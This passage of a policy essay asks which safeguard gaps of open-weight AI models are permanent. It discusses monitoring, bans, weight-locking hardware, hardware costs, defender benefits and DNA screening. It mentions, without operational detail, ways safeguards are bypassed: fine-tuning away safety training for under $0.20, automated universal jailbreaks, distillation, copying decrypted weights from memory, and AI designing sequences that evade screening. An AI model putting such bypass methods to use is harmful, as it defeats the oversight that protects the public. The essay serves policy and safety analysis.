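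Finally, both models should face the same generation of attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses for the best-defended systems. A closed model that withstood human experts for seven hours in 2025 might not withstand this technique for as long. If testers compare its 2025 result with an open-weight model's result from late 2026, the safeguard lag looks longer than it is because the closed model faced weaker attacks.

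## Deciding which gaps are permanent

Publishing better-protected models may close some of the safeguard gaps, but it can't close the gap left by account bans, because no improvement to a model lets anyone ban the person who runs it. A government deciding whether to wait for better safeguards, or a funder deciding which research to support, needs to know whether a gap is permanent.

### Why some safeguards can't reach a self-run copy

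The argument for permanence has four steps:

1. Some safeguards work only through an operator who sees or controls each use of the model.
2. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model are its operator.
3. An operator can choose not to apply such a safeguard to itself.
4. These safeguards therefore can't restrain people who run their own copy and don't want them.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that whoever deploys a closed model fully controls the points of access to it. Publishing the weights lets other people create their own points of access on computers the developer may not know about.

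The argument applies only to people who don't want the safeguards. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can log what its staff ask, cut off an employee who misuses the model and install every patch. The hospital is then the operator and its staff are the users, much as on a commercial service. The safeguards fail when the person they should restrain also controls the computer, as with a ransomware author who runs a model on their own machine.

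| Safeguard | What the operator needs | What an unwilling holder can do | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sight of requests and answers | Keep them on a private machine | Monitoring by hosts, and study of altered versions that people publish |
| Account bans | Control over who can reach the running model | Use the model without an account | Bans by hosts and by other services the attacker needs |
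| Identity checks | A point where people must apply for access | Get the file from someone who already has it | Checks by hosts, or gated downloads for a small group |
| Rate limits | A count of each customer's use and a way to delay it | Run the model as fast as the hardware allows | The cost of hardware |
| Forced patches | Control over which version runs | Keep the old version | Voluntary updates, and updates by hosts for their customers |
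| Recall | Control over every copy | Keep a copy offline | Removal from download sites, or a staged release that delays publication |

The measure is permanently absent for that copy, but the difference in risk may not be permanent. A model's weights might contain too little dangerous knowledge to help an attacker, or the attack might stop working. Some users can also still be reached, because many people use open-weight models through hosts, which can apply every measure in the table to their own customers.

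The law can address some of the other gaps. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the United States could ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban against download sites and cloud companies. He compares this with gun control, which governments impose even though some criminals will still get guns. A ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies.

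MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies and about some attackers who would have to rent a large machine. But the ban wouldn't affect someone who had already downloaded the weights and owned the hardware. MacCarthy also accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore companies and computers, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

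The argument assumes that people who have the weights can run them on any computer they like. Encryption could prevent that. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for AI processors in users' own devices. The manufacturer gives each device a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to the device, and fuses a private key into the chip, where software can't read it. The developer encrypts the weights with a separate key, encrypts that key with the device's public key, and sends it to the device. The chip decrypts the weights only as they travel from memory to the AI processor. Someone who copies the encrypted file to another device can't run it.

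*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two designs that bind the weights more tightly. One uses tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that a model runs correctly only on the matching chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a looser design, an encrypted file format that works with software alone. This is easier to adopt, but people who control the whole machine might be able to copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

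Licensing the chips that run a model could restore some of the missing safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes operating licences that a chip can check offline. If a licence expires without being renewed, the chip slows down or stops. The issuer could refuse to renew a licence after learning of misuse, which would work like a delayed ban. With 30-day licences, the ban would take effect about 15 days after the discovery on average. The issuer could also renew licences only for users who had installed the latest patch. But a licence doesn't show the issuer what anyone asks the model, so the issuer would still have to learn of the misuse another way.

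Companies already protect closed models on customers' premises in a similar way. Nvidia announced that customers could run Google's Gemini in their own data centres on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which support confidential computing, meaning that the hardware protects data and code while they are in use. According to The Paypers, this protects the model's owner against unauthorised access or tampering. These claims come from the suppliers, and they apply to selected customers using a cloud system that Google manages. An open-weight developer, by contrast, would have to protect files that anyone can download and attack for years.

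Nobody has demonstrated this for a leading open-weight model. Tse and colleagues consider encryption promising but unproven at that scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that most confidential computing still relies on general-purpose processors. In one evaluation, graphics processors ran DeepSeek models about 12 times faster than general-purpose ones on average. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) takes another approach, using a small set of a model's most important weights as the key, but leaves large language models to future work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank security priorities. A tamper-proof module for storing weights, listed as something engineers still have to design and build, came eighth in importance.

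Even if a lock worked perfectly, the model would no longer be open-weight in the sense used here, because not everyone who downloaded it could run it. *Beyond the Binary* describes a milder version, Deep-Lock, which might prevent people from modifying a model without a key. That would also remove one of the defining freedoms of an open-weight model. A locked model resembles a hosted service running on computers in the customer's building. The customer's data can stay private, but the provider could end the service, and researchers couldn't freely examine the weights.

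A failed lock is also harder to repair than a failed filter. If someone extracts the decrypted weights from one device and publishes them, anyone can get an unlocked copy, and the developer can't lock it again.

Chips could in principle also restrict models that are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests limiting how much computing a chip will do for unverified work. Whoever set that limit would have some control over a self-run copy, so the second step of the argument would no longer fully hold. However, chips without such controls will stay in use for years, and according to the paper, adoption by manufacturers is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Operator safeguards are therefore permanently absent only for people who fully control their hardware, which for now includes anyone who owns a suitable machine.

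### How much protection expensive hardware gives

Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced attackers pose most of the danger of malicious use of the largest open-weight models, because these models are so demanding to run and retrain. That difficulty protects against other attackers today, but less so as costs fall.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year. At that rate, a machine that costs $100,000 now would take about 11 years to fall to $2,000. But attackers can use any model that has the ability they need, and the price of a given ability has fallen much faster. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper hardware would only have about halved the cost over that period, so the remaining 140-fold reduction must have come from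 elsewhere, such as smaller models and more efficient software.

Like a rate limit, the cost of hardware does little to stop someone who needs only one answer. An old server with enough memory for a large model might produce only one token a second. That would be too slow for attacking thousands of computers, but the server could write a 5,000-token set of instructions in less than an hour and a half.

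### Closed services fail too

Closed services also miss some misuse, and attackers get past their safeguards. MacCarthy writes that users can remove a closed model's safety features by fine-tuning it, or bypass them by distilling its abilities into another model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

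These failures reduce the advantage of a closed service, but a self-run copy still has no outside operator who can step in. OpenAI ran the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own computers, so it could inspect the training examples, delete the altered version and close the account. If a company never checks for such abuse, its users may be hardly safer than if it had published the weights, although it could start checking at any time.

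Distillation produces new weights, and if the distiller keeps them, the original developer has no control over the new model. The developer of a closed model also has no control over a stolen copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that many people have access to a model's weights during its development, and recommends giving access only to those who need it, for as long as they need it. A thief who runs stolen weights privately faces no more monitoring than someone who downloaded an open-weight model. The argument that a gap is permanent therefore depends on who controls a copy of the weights, regardless of whether the developer calls the model open or closed.

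### Whether open weights help defenders more

If open models strengthen defence as much as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* predicts, publishing one could reduce total harm even though nobody can ban its worst users. The imagined open-weight model Oak leads to 1.6 more attacks on hospitals a year than its closed rival, Cedar. If hospitals' security teams used Oak to prevent two other attacks a year, publishing it would leave hospitals slightly safer overall.

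The evidence that defenders benefit more is weak. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against every possible one. AI tools are also too unreliable for defenders to fully trust them in the systems attackers are most likely to target. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that attackers can reuse an exploit indefinitely.

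The balance may also differ from one danger to another. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within hours of finding a flaw. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei's best case for biology is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, and he still counts that as a multi-year effort. A finding that open weights help hospital security teams would therefore be weak evidence about biological weapons.

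Any comparison should also count only the benefits that require open weights. If vetted access to a closed model would have helped a security team just as much, publishing the weights added nothing for that team. Some teams do need their own copy, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse an attack on the company.

### Whether society can adapt in time

Society may be able to prepare for a dangerous ability before an open-weight model has it. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a select group of companies and agencies, which used it to fix vulnerabilities in their systems and browsers. Attackers without access would have to wait for another model with the same skills.

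Suppose defenders need A months to prepare, starting when a closed model first has the ability, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after K months. If A is larger than K, people are exposed for A − K months. With a five-month lag, a defence that takes three months is ready in time, but one that takes two years leaves people exposed for 19 months.

Defenders get no warning from the lag if the open-weight model comes first. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that if open models seem likely to catch up with closed ones, developers of open models should have to give defenders access for a fixed period before publishing the weights. Fixing the period would give officials and lobbyists less opportunity to drag out the process, but it would also make it harder to allow more time when defences are unusually slow to prepare.

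Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses. To make a modified pathogen, someone has to turn a digital design into physical DNA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes synthetic DNA as probably the most straightforward route, partly because attackers then don't have to obtain infectious material. A company that sells synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse any that match, even when no AI company could monitor the customer.

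AI can also weaken this defence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that screening has often relied on similarity to known threats, but AI can help design a sequence that looks different and does the same harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, recommends restricting all models' ability to evade screening. Other sensitive skills, such as operating laboratory robots, could remain available through tiered access.

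Benchtop machines that make DNA create another gap, because their owners may not need to order from a company that screens. The manufacturer could build screening into the machine, but would have to keep the owner from disabling it, much as an AI developer has to protect a model's refusals from someone who holds the weights.

Adaptation can shrink the difference in risk while the difference in safeguards stays the same. Without adaptation, Oak leads to 1.8 extra attacks a year and Cedar to 0.2. Suppose hospitals then install better backups and patch their systems faster, so that nine out of ten of these attacks fail. These changes would give nobody more control over copies of Oak, but Oak would now lead to only 0.18 successful attacks a year and Cedar to 0.02. Oak would still be nine times as dangerous, but the difference would have fallen from 1.6 attacks a year to 0.16, or about one every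 six years.

### Confusing "not yet" with "impossible"

eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes Amodei as writing that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw released weights. These are different kinds of gap. Guardrails are difficult partly because of the current state of research, which may improve. Whoever hosts a copy can monitor its use, but an outsider usually can't. Only the inability to withdraw weights applies to every published model.

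Open-weight models could still gain durable safeguards, even though their refusals are weak today. Filtering the training data already makes some harmful abilities harder to restore, and Thinking Machines is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. These approaches have not solved the problem for the strongest models, but they do not require control over the user's computer.

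Overstating how many safeguards are impossible for open models can also serve commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that rules resulting from this scrutiny could entrench the largest companies.

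The opposite mistake is to expect research to restore an operator's control. Tse and colleagues describe monitoring of released open-weight models as "methodologically underdeveloped". Better methods could help hosts detect misuse and help investigators trace altered models that people publish, but they wouldn't make monitoring as complete as it is on a hosted service, because they wouldn't reveal what someone does with a model on an offline computer.

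One way to avoid both mistakes is to ask how much the holder of a model would have to spend to remove the safeguard. Removing the effect of a data filter cost less than $100 in computing in the experiments so far, and better methods might raise that to thousands or millions. Avoiding an account ban on a self-run copy costs nothing, however well the developer designs its ban system. An estimate of the filter's strength needs a date because next year's research may change it, but bans will cost nothing to avoid for as long as the holder controls the hardware.
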